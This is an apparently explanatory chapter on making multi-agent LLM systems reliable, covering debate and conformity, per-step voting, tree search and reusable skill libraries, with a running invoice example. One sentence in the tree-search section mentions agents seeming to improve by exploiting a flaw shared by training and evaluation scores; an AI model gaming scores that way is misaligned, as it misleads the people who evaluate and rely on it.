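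The argument holds only if a wrong answer is as persuasive as a right one. The weights depend on which agent gave which answer, not on the reasons given. A clear proof, or a supplier's address that the others overlooked, should persuade more than a bare number, which would raise the average. The agent that miscounted the gems did correct itself after reading a better solution. Du and colleagues also show debates in which every agent started with a wrong answer and the group finished with the right one. But they show other debates that ended in the wrong answer, and they give examples of each outcome without counts.

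### When a correct minority gives way

Suppose three agents read the Vancouver invoice. Two record US dollars, and the third notices the address and records Canadian dollars. A vote gets the currency wrong by two to one. In a debate, the third agent might convince the others by pointing out the address, or it might give in. If it gives in, all three final answers agree, and anyone who sees only those answers would think the currency was certain.

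In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. The tasks included medical questions, finance and programming, and the agents used open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. A language model labelled the errors, and its labels closely matched human annotators' labels on a sample of 200 debates.

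The same kinds of reasoning error appeared in successful debates, so the researchers compared the failures with 500 successes:

| Error in the debate | Debates that succeeded | Debates that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of a tool or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the problem | 8% | 60% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful groups make about as many mistakes as unsuccessful ones but recover from them. Part of this difference probably comes from the labels, because a group that ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, kept a wrong view of the problem. The timing of the errors is more informative. Individual reasoning errors were most common in the first round, and consensus errors increased in the second, when agents first read each other's answers. Later rounds contained more failed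 attempts at recovery.

Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made reasoning errors less common, but the larger groups more often suppressed a correct minority answer, and the overall failure rate did not change significantly.

Models often follow a majority even when they have no reason to. ScienceAlert's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes an experiment in which agents chose between two meaningless options. The researchers showed one agent at a time what all the others had chosen and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and were not told to agree, yet most models tended to pick the more popular option. Llama 3 70B could reach a consensus in groups of up to about 30 agents, and GPT-4o in groups of up to about 80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached one even with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. More capable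 models generally kept a consensus in larger groups, so better models may not eliminate conformity.

Following the majority does no harm when a question has no right answer, but it can lead to errors when there is one. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that models that did very well on a simple visual test when working alone gave wrong answers under peer pressure.

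Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested a case between these two, in which some options are better than others but none is correct. They copied the design of Music Lab, an experiment on how people choose unfamiliar songs when they can see what others chose. Large populations of agents recommended songs with or without seeing a running count of earlier recommendations. When agents could see the counts, a few early choices could set off a cascade, and the final rankings became extreme, hard to predict and increasingly unrelated to the songs' appeal. The agents were generally much more prone to such cascades than people, and their cascades were less likely to self-correct.

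A group of agents can even settle on an option that its members disfavour when asked alone. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, found that some populations did this in a game in which random pairs of agents each pick a word and earn a reward if the words match. Testing one agent therefore does not always show what a group will choose.

The agents in these experiments saw only choices, counts or words, not the arguments that agents exchange in a debate. A harness can reduce the pressure by saving every agent's first answer before any agent reads another's. The saved answers also show where the agents disagreed. If two agents answer US dollars and one answers Canadian dollars, that is a good reason to look up the supplier's earlier invoices, whichever answer wins the vote.

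### Conditions that favour debate

Debate should help if correct answers influence the agents more than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues changed the procedure to favour correct answers and preserve them between rounds, which worked better than ordinary debate. In real use, the correct answers are not known in advance, so a harness needs evidence of correctness, such as a test result or a reliable measure of confidence.

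Pitre and colleagues found that access to evidence made the largest difference of the features they varied. Giving the agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. Explicit roles had no detectable effect, and a hierarchy made the agents switch back and forth less but did not reduce failures. A single agent would probably also have done better with the search tool, so the result supports search more than debate.

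*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* makes a related criticism of this research, that a group of agents with more tools or longer transcripts than another may score better because of the extra information. The paper compared five ways of coordinating agents on 100 questions from a prediction market, all with Claude Opus 4.6, the same tools and no web search. Seeking consensus stood out somewhat from the other arrangements, but no pairwise difference remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The arrangements did use different amounts of compute, which the paper reports as part of what each one requires.

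Using different models may also help, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Du and colleagues had ChatGPT debate Google's Bard on 20 maths problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and together they solved 17. The test was very small, but Pitre and colleagues also found that groups of agents running the same model had more trouble recovering from errors. In the 2023 experiments, prompts that made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers, which fits the evidence on conformity.

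### Voting on every step

Voting on a final answer is little use for a very long task, because almost every attempt contains an error somewhere. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, therefore voted on each step before going on to the next. Their system, MAKER, has three parts:

- **One step per call.** Each call receives the instructions, the current state of the task and little else. It returns one action and the state that results. The model never reads a long record of its own mistakes, so self-conditioning cannot build up.
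- **Voting.** The harness collects replies until one answer has *k* more votes than any other.
- **Discarding suspicious replies.** The harness throws away replies that are too long or have the wrong format, and asks again. Early tests had suggested that a confused model tends to ramble and to break the format, so repairing the format would let bad reasoning through.

To see how reliable the vote is, suppose that each reply is correct with probability *p* and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. If the correct answer wins after the wrong one has received *j* votes, there are *k* + *j* correct replies and *j* wrong ones. A particular sequence of these replies has probability *p*ᵏ⁺ʲ(1 − *p*)ʲ. Switching every correct vote to wrong and every wrong vote to correct gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁺ʲ. The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times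 as likely as the second, whatever the value of *j*. These are the odds that the correct answer wins the vote, so its probability of winning is

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

With *k* = 1, the first reply wins and the formula gives *p*. If *p* is above 0.5, raising *k* enough brings the probability as close to 1 as desired. A single wrong answer is the worst case, because wrong votes split among several answers are easier to beat. The formula also assumes that the replies are independent and that the harness can detect when two replies give the same answer.

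Each step needs about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes on average, only slightly more than *k* when *p* is close to 1. The *k* needed for a given chance of finishing the whole task grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost for *s* steps grows as *s* ln *s*, which is slow enough to make very long tasks affordable. If each call covers several steps, the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call, because the replies have to agree on every step.

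### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player must move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

MAKER ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, with *k* set to 3. It completed the puzzle without an error. On short replies, the model's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000, so a run without voting would have contained roughly 1,000 mistakes.

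With at least three replies per move, the run took more than 3.1 million model calls. Before starting, the researchers tested several models on a sample of moves and estimated the cost of a full run from each model's price, reply length and error rate. Reasoning models made few errors but cost more per reply. According to the researchers, choosing gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered.

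The puzzle suits the method unusually well because the prompt contained the complete strategy, so the model only had to carry it out, and every move had exactly one right answer. The result shows that voting can hold errors down over a million steps under these conditions. The harness also provided a little external feedback by rejecting any reply whose new state did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle too, but they chose it to study long tasks.

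Even here, the errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole run. Both were wrong on many more moves when the analysis included overlong replies and repaired their formatting. Discarding those replies reduced the number.

Move 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other move. Two of the competing answers made the same illegal move, apparently because the model had read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end. They put the disk in different places in the new state, so the harness counted them as different answers. If it had compared only the moves, it would have counted the votes for the illegal move together.

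### Shared errors on the invoice

The invoice agent gets each step right with probability 0.98 and completes 20 steps correctly 67% of the time. With a vote at every step and *k* = 2, the chance of getting one step right rises to

0.98² / (0.98² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.9996,

and the chance of getting all 20 right rises to about 99%. This takes about 42 model calls instead of 20, which would be a bargain.

But this calculation assumes that errors are independent. Suppose that half of the agent's errors are shared, so that on 1% of steps every reply is wrong in the same way and the vote is unanimous but wrong. Even if voting removed all the other errors, the agent would complete only 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of its tasks correctly.

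| Lead required (*k*) | All errors independent | Every reply wrong on 1% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 | 99.98% | 81.8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 81.8% |

Almost all the benefit comes from the first extra vote. After that, the company would pay for more replies and get nothing back.

Voting makes the model's usual answer more likely, whether or not that answer is right, so an average success rate is not enough to predict its effect on the currency step. A model that reads the currency correctly 70% of the time might have a 70% chance on every invoice, in which case a vote with *k* = 3 raises its accuracy to 93%. Or it might always read the same 70% of invoices correctly and always misread the other 30%, in which case voting changes nothing. On an invoice that the model misreads 60% of the time, the same vote lowers the chance of a correct answer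 from 40% to 23%.

A company can check whether a model repeats its errors by running the same step more than once on invoices with known answers. Before their full run, Meyerson and colleagues did a similar test by having gpt-4.1-mini attempt each of 10,000 sample moves twice. It got none of them wrong both times.

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, propose a similar system for business tasks. They calculate that a majority vote among five agents reduces a 5% error rate to 0.11%. Lyzr, the company behind the system, reports that it was 14,700 times as reliable as a single agent. The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. The paper justifies this by the use of different random seeds and sampling temperatures, though it also analyses correlated errors. But every agent still sees the same invoice, with a dollar sign that doesn't show which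 country's dollar is meant. The system also runs each step on models from different companies, which is more promising, but those models may all tend to read "$" as US dollars.

Rewording the prompt for each vote, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest, could keep the votes from all sharing an error that depends on a particular phrasing, but it cannot supply a fact that the prompt lacks, such as the supplier's address.

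### Tasks without steps to vote on

Patel and colleagues require each step to be as small as possible, to have one correct result and to allow an objective check. Converting an amount at a known exchange rate meets these conditions. Much of the work that companies give to agents does not:

- **Programming.** Two correct programs seldom have the same text, so a count of identical answers would find no winner. Running tests is a better way to choose between them.
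- **Research.** Several next searches may be equally sensible, and nobody knows in advance how many the task will need. Votes would split between good options, whereas tree search can score partial solutions and pursue more than one.
- **Large projects.** The state of the Hanoi puzzle is a list of 20 disks, which fits easily into every prompt. The state of a large software project does not, and a summary may omit the detail that matters.
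- **Matters of judgement.** An invoice for "consulting, March" may or may not match an order for "advisory support". If the company has no rule for such cases, a vote only shows which reading the model prefers.

Patel and colleagues deal with differences in wording by grouping replies with similar meanings. This allows voting on more steps, but the grouping can introduce errors. A grouping program might put "12,400 USD" and "12,400 CAD" together because they differ by a single word.

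MAKER also needs the task divided into steps, which Meyerson and colleagues supplied in advance. In a preliminary experiment, they instead let agents propose ways to divide a problem and vote on the proposals. With enough votes, this version solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Each multiplication has one correct answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents could divide up an open-ended project.

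Agents have to vote on an action that affects the outside world before the harness carries it out. If three agents each made the payment in step 20 and then compared results, the supplier would receive three payments. The harness has to collect votes on the proposed payment, including the amount and currency, and send the winning version once.

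## Tree search over reasoning steps

When agents vote on every step, the harness keeps only the winning answer. Tree search also keeps some of the others, so the agent can go back to one if its first choice fails. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the branch scores are and whether the agent can actually return to an earlier point.

### Tree of Thoughts

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, introduced the best-known version. A thought is a piece of text that moves the solution forward, such as one equation or a short plan. It has to be small enough for the model to write several different ones, and large enough for the model to judge. A node is a partial solution,

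*s* = [*x*, *z*₁, …, *z*ᵢ],

where *x* is the problem and *z*₁ to *z*ᵢ are the thoughts so far. Each branch leads to a new node with one more thought.

The same model proposes thoughts and scores nodes. It can propose the next thoughts in separate calls, which gives more variety when thoughts are long, or list them in one call, which avoids duplicates when thoughts are short. It can score each node by labeling it "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", or it can compare several nodes and vote for the best.

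A conventional search algorithm then chooses where to continue. Breadth-first search extends every surviving partial solution by one thought and keeps the *b* highest-scoring nodes. Depth-first search follows the most promising branch until it reaches an answer or the score falls below a threshold, then returns to the parent node and tries the next candidate.

### A Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player must use each of four numbers once, with the four basic operations, to make 24. If the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose these first equations:

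| First equation | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes |
| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | No |

If the scores are accurate, a breadth-first search with *b* = 2 keeps the first and third nodes. From the first, the model might propose 4 + 4 = 8, leaving 8 and 10, or 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6. Only the subtraction leads to a solution, 4 × 6 = 24. A depth-first search that tried 4 + 4 first would reach a dead end, return to 4, 4 and 10, and try 10 − 4.

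A single chain of thought that begins with 4 + 9 cannot recover. Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of GPT-4's chains had already failed after the first equation. They tested 100 fairly hard games in May 2023:

| Method | Games solved | Tokens generated per game | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% | 1,800 | $0.13 |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49% | 6,700 | $0.47 |
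| Tree of Thoughts, *b* = 5 | 74% | 5,500 | $0.74 |

A single chain of thought solved 4% of games, and Tree of Thoughts with *b* = 1 solved 45%. The search solved games that 100 separate attempts did not, but its cost works out at $1.00 per game solved, compared with $0.96 for chains of thought and $0.39 for direct answers. On 100 school maths problems, which GPT-4 already handled well, a simpler version of the search raised accuracy from 86% to 90%.

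### Monte Carlo tree search in LATS

Tree of Thoughts gets no information from outside the model. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, extended tree search to agents that act and read the results. In their method, LATS, a node contains the task and all the actions and observations so far. LATS uses Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that had been successful in the board game Go, and repeats four stages:

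1. Selection: starting from the first node, the harness moves to the child with the highest selection value, and repeats this until it reaches a node with no children.
2. Expansion: the model samples several actions from that node, usually five. The environment carries out each one, and the results become new nodes.
3. Simulation: the agent continues from the most promising new node until the attempt ends and the environment returns a reward, *r*.
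4. Backpropagation: the harness uses *r* to update the average value of every node on the path.

The selection value is

UCT(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + *w* √(ln *N*(*p*) / *N*(*s*)).

*V*(*s*) is the estimated value of node *s*, *N*(*s*) is the number of times the search has visited it, and *N*(*p*) is the number of visits to its parent, *p*. The weight *w* sets how much the search explores. For example, suppose *w* = 1 and the search has visited a parent 10 times. One child has an estimated value of 0.7 after eight visits, and another has 0.5 after two. Their selection values are 1.24 and 1.57, so the search tries the second child again despite its lower estimated value.

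A new node has no rewards to average, so the model gives it a first score after reading the environment's response. LATS combines this score with a measure of how often the model proposed the same action. When an attempt fails, the model writes a reflection to use in later attempts, as in Reflexion.

Zhou and colleagues tested LATS with GPT-3.5:

| Task | ReAct | Reflexion | LATS |
|---|---|---|---|
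| HotpotQA, 100 questions | 32% | 51% | 63% |
| HumanEval, short programs | 57% | 68% | 84% |
| MBPP, short programs | 67% | 70% | 81% |
| WebShop, 50 shopping tasks | 28% | 35% | 38% |

With GPT-4, LATS reached 92.7% on HumanEval, only slightly above Reflexion's 91.0%.

The HotpotQA result overstates what LATS could do in practice, because the environment revealed whether each answer was correct and LATS could make up to 50 attempts. More attempts alone did not produce the gain, since the best of 250 ReAct attempts reached only 42%. Removing the model's scores reduced LATS from 63% to 37%, and removing the reflections reduced it to 58%. LATS used an average of about 173,000 tokens for each question it solved.

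### Recovering from an early error

In the *p*ⁿ model, a single wrong step makes the task fail, but a tree search fails only if it has no correct branch left. If the invoice agent proposes two independent candidates at each step, each correct with probability 0.98, both are wrong with probability 0.02² = 0.0004. A perfect scorer would keep a correct candidate whenever there was one, so the agent would complete 20 steps with probability 0.9996²⁰ ≈ 99%, compared with 67% without search.

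Search can also correct a mistake that only becomes visible later. If the euro amount turns out to exceed the order's budget, the agent can return to step 4 and try another currency. Yao and colleagues found that their search got 60% of words right on small crosswords with backtracking and 20% without it.

As with voting, these benefits disappear if every branch makes the same mistake, such as reading "$" as US dollars.

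### How more branches can make the result worse

A search that keeps the highest-scoring branch also favours branches that the scorer overrates. Suppose an invoice has no order number, and the agent proposes several possible orders. Each proposal has a 70% chance of being right and scoring 8 out of 10, a 28% chance of being plainly wrong and scoring 3, and a 2% chance of being wrong but scoring 10 because it happens to match the invoice amount.

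The search chooses correctly when at least one of its *N* proposals is right and none is a coincidental match. If the proposals are independent, the probability of this is 0.98ᴺ − 0.28ᴺ.

| Proposals | Chance of choosing the right order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 50 | 36% |

The scorer is equally accurate in every row. The first few extra proposals help because they make it likely that at least one is right. After that, each new proposal mainly adds another chance that the scorer will give a wrong order a perfect score.

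Developers often train a separate model to do the scoring. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes process reward models, which judge individual steps, from outcome reward models, which judge whole solutions. It reports that process reward models generally guide a search better. One early process reward model learned from 800,000 human-labelled steps.

Learned scorers can still discard the right branches. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared a breadth-first search with repeated sampling. In repeated sampling, the model writes several separate solutions. They counted a problem as solved if any finished solution was right. The table shows the search's lead in percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model. The value model estimates whether a partial solution will lead to the right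 answer, while the process reward model judges whether each step is correct.

| Maths problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Hardest level | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Hardest level, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

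Search did better when each method produced one solution but did worse when each produced 32. The loss was greatest on hard problems, where search should be most useful. In 77% to 89% of the failures with the value model, the search found a workable partial solution but discarded it.

This measure favours repeated sampling because it ignores the work of finding the correct solution among the 32. The loss therefore matters most when there is a reliable final check, such as a good set of tests for a program.

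Pruning caused similar failures in Tree of Thoughts. In the crosswords, GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct solution because it did not recognise a rare word such as "agend". Without pruning, the search found the full solution to four of the 20 puzzles, including three that it missed with pruning. But it selected only one of those four as its final answer, and it got fewer words right overall.

Step-level scores have become more common because a single pass or fail at the end of a long task gives little information about what went wrong. Chen and colleagues warn that researchers may train and evaluate agents with scores that share mistaken assumptions about progress. An agent could then seem to improve by exploiting a flaw in the training score that the evaluation score also has.

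### Going back in the outside world

Tree of Thoughts can return to any node by restoring its text. LATS must also restore the environment to its earlier state, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge is not always possible. WebShop is a simulated shop, so LATS could buy the wrong product there, see the score and start again. The invoice agent can delete a draft entry but cannot reverse a payment.

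Restoring a state is difficult even in programming. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that work in Docker containers, which are isolated environments for running software. Saving and restoring a container can break its background processes. Replaying the earlier commands takes time and may produce a different result.

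Two methods search without returning to earlier steps. In one-step lookahead, the model proposes several actions, a learned scorer rates them, and the harness carries out only the highest-rated one. In trajectory selection, the agent makes several complete attempts in separate containers and the scorer chooses one. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the success rate of a fine-tuned model with 72 billion parameters rose from 22.8% to 32.4% with lookahead, to 37.6% with selection among ten attempts, and to 44.1% with both.

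Lookahead also works for a payment, because the scorer can compare proposed payments before the harness sends one. A company may require a person's approval at the same point. Trajectory selection would have to stop each attempt after step 19, before the payment.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) is a tree search for web agents that treats some actions as irreversible. It explores safe actions first and postpones those likely to change stored data, such as submitting a form. To return to an earlier state, it opens a saved address in a new browser tab and repeats the remaining actions needed to reach that state. It compares each page with a saved copy and abandons the return if they differ. After an irreversible action, it stops treating all earlier nodes as places to return to and starts a new tree from the current page.

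WebOperator identifies risky actions in two ways. Before a click, simple rules flag buttons that might change data, but only about 37% of flagged actions changed any. After the click, the harness checks what kind of request the browser sent. This check is more reliable, but it would detect a payment only after it had gone through.

Dihan and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time, using GPT-4o on 155 web tasks. A basic ReAct agent succeeded on 47.7% of them. Filtering out invalid actions and comparing several varied proposals raised this to 54.8% without backtracking. Adding a simple tree search then lowered it to 51.6%, a drop of only five tasks that could be due to chance. The complete system reached 60.0%, so more than half of the total improvement came before tree search was added.

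### Reasoning models that already search

Reasoning models can try an approach, reject it and return to an earlier idea within one long response. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed search trees from what models wrote while playing a game. In general, models that searched more won more often. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B from medium to high led to larger trees and more wins. The paper presents this as causal evidence that search improves play, but the extra reasoning may also have helped in other ways.

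An outer search may add little to such a model on problems it can solve by reasoning alone. *HyPER* (2026) tested a Qwen3 thinking model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, giving each method roughly equal compute. A majority vote among separate solutions got 83.3% right. One form of tree search got 80.0% with eight branches and 83.3% with 16, and two others got 73.3%. Tree search therefore showed no benefit, but the largest gap was three problems, too few to establish that it does harm. The paper suggests that an outer search interrupts the kind of reasoning the model learned to produce.

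*Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) is more favourable to outer search. On tasks that involve inferring a likely explanation, older models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and a specially designed search beat a 120-billion-parameter thinking model that used voting. This shows that a search designed for a task can make up for a weaker model, but not that the thinking model would gain from the same search. The paper says the search is hard to apply to thinking models because they sketch out the whole argument first.

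*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead searches over larger pieces of work, each of which may take many steps. The model writes a short summary, called a card, for every node. It later reads all the cards, chooses a node to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there. The harness then restores the context for that path and, in programming tasks, a saved copy of the code.

On a test of research questions, a trained 4-billion-parameter model answered 48.8% correctly with TreeFlex and 41.5% with ReAct, but TreeFlex generated about seven times as many tokens as ReAct. On SWE-bench Verified, a 9-billion-parameter model with thinking switched on solved 54.9% of tasks with TreeFlex, compared with 43.3% for FoldAgent, a system that hands subtasks to temporary branches and keeps only their reports. TreeFlex took 29 minutes per attempt, and FoldAgent took six.

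Two details make it doubtful that backtracking explains the programming result. Before training, a better prompt raised FoldAgent to 49.5%, close to TreeFlex's 51.1%. Training then raised TreeFlex's success rate while the share of attempts that returned to an earlier node fell from 43% to 12%. Much of the benefit may come from working in short segments with a clean context.

An outer search probably helps a reasoning model most when a branch brings in new information, such as a document or a test result. The model can reconsider an equation without help, but it cannot learn a test's result until the test is run.

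### What a person can inspect

A tree records alternatives that an ordinary trajectory leaves out. In *LiteWebAgent* (2025), a toolkit for web agents, each node stores an action and its evaluation, so a person can follow the nodes back to the start and reconstruct any path. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) gives an example in which an agent choosing between recipes scores one 1.0 and another 0.95, opens the first and never tries the second. The tree includes both scores, so a person can see that the choice was close.

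This could help with the Vancouver invoice, where the ordinary trajectory contains only "12,400.00 USD". If the agent considered both currencies at step 4 and scored US dollars 0.90 and Canadian dollars 0.85, a clerk reading the tree would see that the currency was in doubt.

A low score does not show that a branch was wrong, because the agent may never have explored it. The tree also omits any interpretation the model did not propose, so it might contain dozens of ways to process the invoice in US dollars and none in Canadian dollars. Reading the whole tree takes time, since LATS expanded an average of about 67 nodes for each HotpotQA question it solved. TreeFlex's cards are quicker to read, but the model writes them and may leave out the supplier's address. If a reasoning model searches within its own text, a person first has to work out where each branch begins and ends.

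## Libraries of reusable skills

Voting and tree search require extra model calls on every task. A skill library saves working procedures, as code or written instructions, so the agent can reuse them in later tasks. Reusing a correct skill gives the agent fewer chances to make a mistake, but a faulty skill causes the same mistake in every task that uses it.

### Voyager, from task to stored program

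Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, describe an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. The agent works in a cycle:

1. Propose a task. GPT-4 reads the overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible, the agent's inventory and surroundings, and a list of earlier successes and failures. It then suggests a task that should not be too hard.
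2. Retrieve skills. GPT-3.5 drafts a general approach to the task. The harness turns this text and recent feedback from the game into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning. It then finds the five stored skills whose descriptions have the closest embeddings.
3. Write code. GPT-4 writes a program for the task and can build on the retrieved skills. The prompt asks for generic code that later programs can reuse.
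4. Repair the code. The harness runs the program and returns any errors and messages from the game, such as a report that a shovel needs two more sticks. In one case GPT-4 tried to make an "acacia axe", learned from the error that no such item exists, and rewrote the program to make a wooden axe.
5. Check the result. A second copy of GPT-4 reads the task and the agent's current state, and judges whether the agent succeeded. If not, it suggests what to change. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
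6. Store the program. GPT-3.5 writes a description, and the harness files the program under the embedding of that description.

Stored programs can call one another, so the agent can build a complicated skill from simpler ones.

### What the library and the self-check contributed

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. Without its skill library, it made wooden and stone tools about as quickly, but it needed 29 rounds instead of 21 to make an iron tool, and its discoveries tended to level off later in the run. It made a diamond tool in one of three runs with the library and in none without it, which is only thin evidence that the library helps with diamond tools.

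Wang, Xie and colleagues also put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks, with three attempts at each. The table shows the average number of rounds in successful attempts.

| Task | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (one attempt failed) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

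The library mainly saved work here, since the agent already succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without it. It helped AutoGPT, an early general-purpose agent, more: AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in four with Voyager's library.

Removing the self-check reduced the number of items the agent found by 73%, more than removing any other kind of feedback. Without the check, the agent had no good way to decide when to retry a task and when to move on. The figure measures progress in the game, so it does not show how many faulty programs the check kept out of the library. The check sometimes did not count spider string in the inventory as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider, an error that rejects a good program. If the check instead passes a task that failed, a bad program is stored in the library.

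### Fewer steps, but shared errors

Suppose a tested program takes over eight of the invoice agent's 20 steps. The agent now has 12 ordinary steps and one call to the program, each of which it gets right 98% of the time. If the program itself works 99.9% of the time, the agent handles an invoice correctly with probability

0.98¹³ × 0.999 ≈ 77%,

compared with 67% before. In general, replacing *m* steps with one call to a program that works with probability *q* helps if *q* > *p*ᵐ⁻¹. For eight steps, the break-even value is only 87%, so even a program that mishandles one invoice in ten would raise the average.

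Reusing a saved method can change how errors are distributed without changing their average number. Suppose the company receives 12 invoices from Canadian suppliers in a month, and the agent has a 70% chance of reading the currency correctly on each. If it works out each currency afresh, and its errors are independent, it gets 3.6 wrong on average. If it saves the method from one run and applies it to all 12, it has a 70% chance of getting them all right and a 30% chance of getting them all wrong. The average is still 3.6, but the chance of a month without errors rises from 1.4% to 70%, and the chance of 12 errors rises from less than one in a million to 30%.

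### A month with a faulty conversion routine

On the first day of the month, the agent pays the Vancouver invoice and overpays by €3,100. The harness labels the run a success and asks the model to save any reusable procedure. The model removes the details of this invoice and stores a short program:

```
def dollars_to_euros(total):
    rate = get_rate("USD", "EUR")
    return total * rate
```

The description reads "Converts a dollar invoice to euros." Over the month, the agent uses the program on 40 American invoices and 12 Canadian ones. The program converts the American invoices correctly. The Canadian invoices total 90,000 Canadian dollars, and the company pays €81,000 for them instead of €58,500.

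All 52 runs end with the label "success", so a harness that ranks skills by their record would treat this one as perfect. The agent also has less opportunity to notice the mistake than before, because it passes a number to the program and receives an amount in euros without having to name the currency. If the agent later writes a program to forecast spending that calls the conversion routine, the forecast will be wrong too.

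The company learns of the error when a supplier reports the overpayment. The shared cause then helps, because the company can correct one program and look up every payment made with it. If there had been 12 separate misreadings instead, someone would have to check each invoice.

### From web workflows to skill files

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to tasks on websites in *Agent Workflow Memory*. Their agent stores workflows, each with a description and a series of example steps. A model extracts these workflows from past runs, choosing parts likely to recur and replacing specific values with placeholders. For example, a run in which the agent bought dry cat food might yield a workflow for finding "{product-name}". An agent that has learned to find a place on a map can later extend that workflow to look up the place's postcode.

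When no worked examples are available, a model judges each run after it ends, and the agent stores workflows only from runs judged successful. The agent can therefore store a workflow from a run that only looked successful, such as the one that overpaid the Vancouver invoice.

GPT-4 with this memory completed 35.5% of the 812 web tasks in WebArena. A similar agent without it completed 15.0% when it read pages in the same format and 23.5% when it also read their underlying code. The memory also reduced the average number of steps from 7.9 to 5.9. Many WebArena tasks are variations on a template, which could make reuse look easier than it is, but the gain remained when the test included only one task from each template (33.2% with the memory and 20.5% without).

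After Anthropic introduced Agent Skills in October 2025, commercial agents such as Codex adopted a simpler format, in which a skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file of instructions and optional scripts. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public collections and partner inventories in spring 2026, including duplicates across sources. A similar count in January had found 37,000.

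Voyager's skills are programs, but about 60% of these skills that the researchers could download consist of a single file of instructions, with no program to run. The model still has to carry out every step, so such a skill may raise the per-step success rate without making the task much shorter.

### Human-curated and model-written skills

SkillsBench runs the same tasks with and without skill files to test whether the files help. Its 87 tasks come from areas such as science, finance and office work, and a program checks each result. Contributors drew the skills from their own expertise or public collections, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task.

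Across 18 combinations of model and harness, these curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was 14.2 points on finance tasks and 12.6 on office tasks.

Li, Liu and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills:

| Agent | Success without skills | Change with curated skills | Change with model-written skills |
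|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

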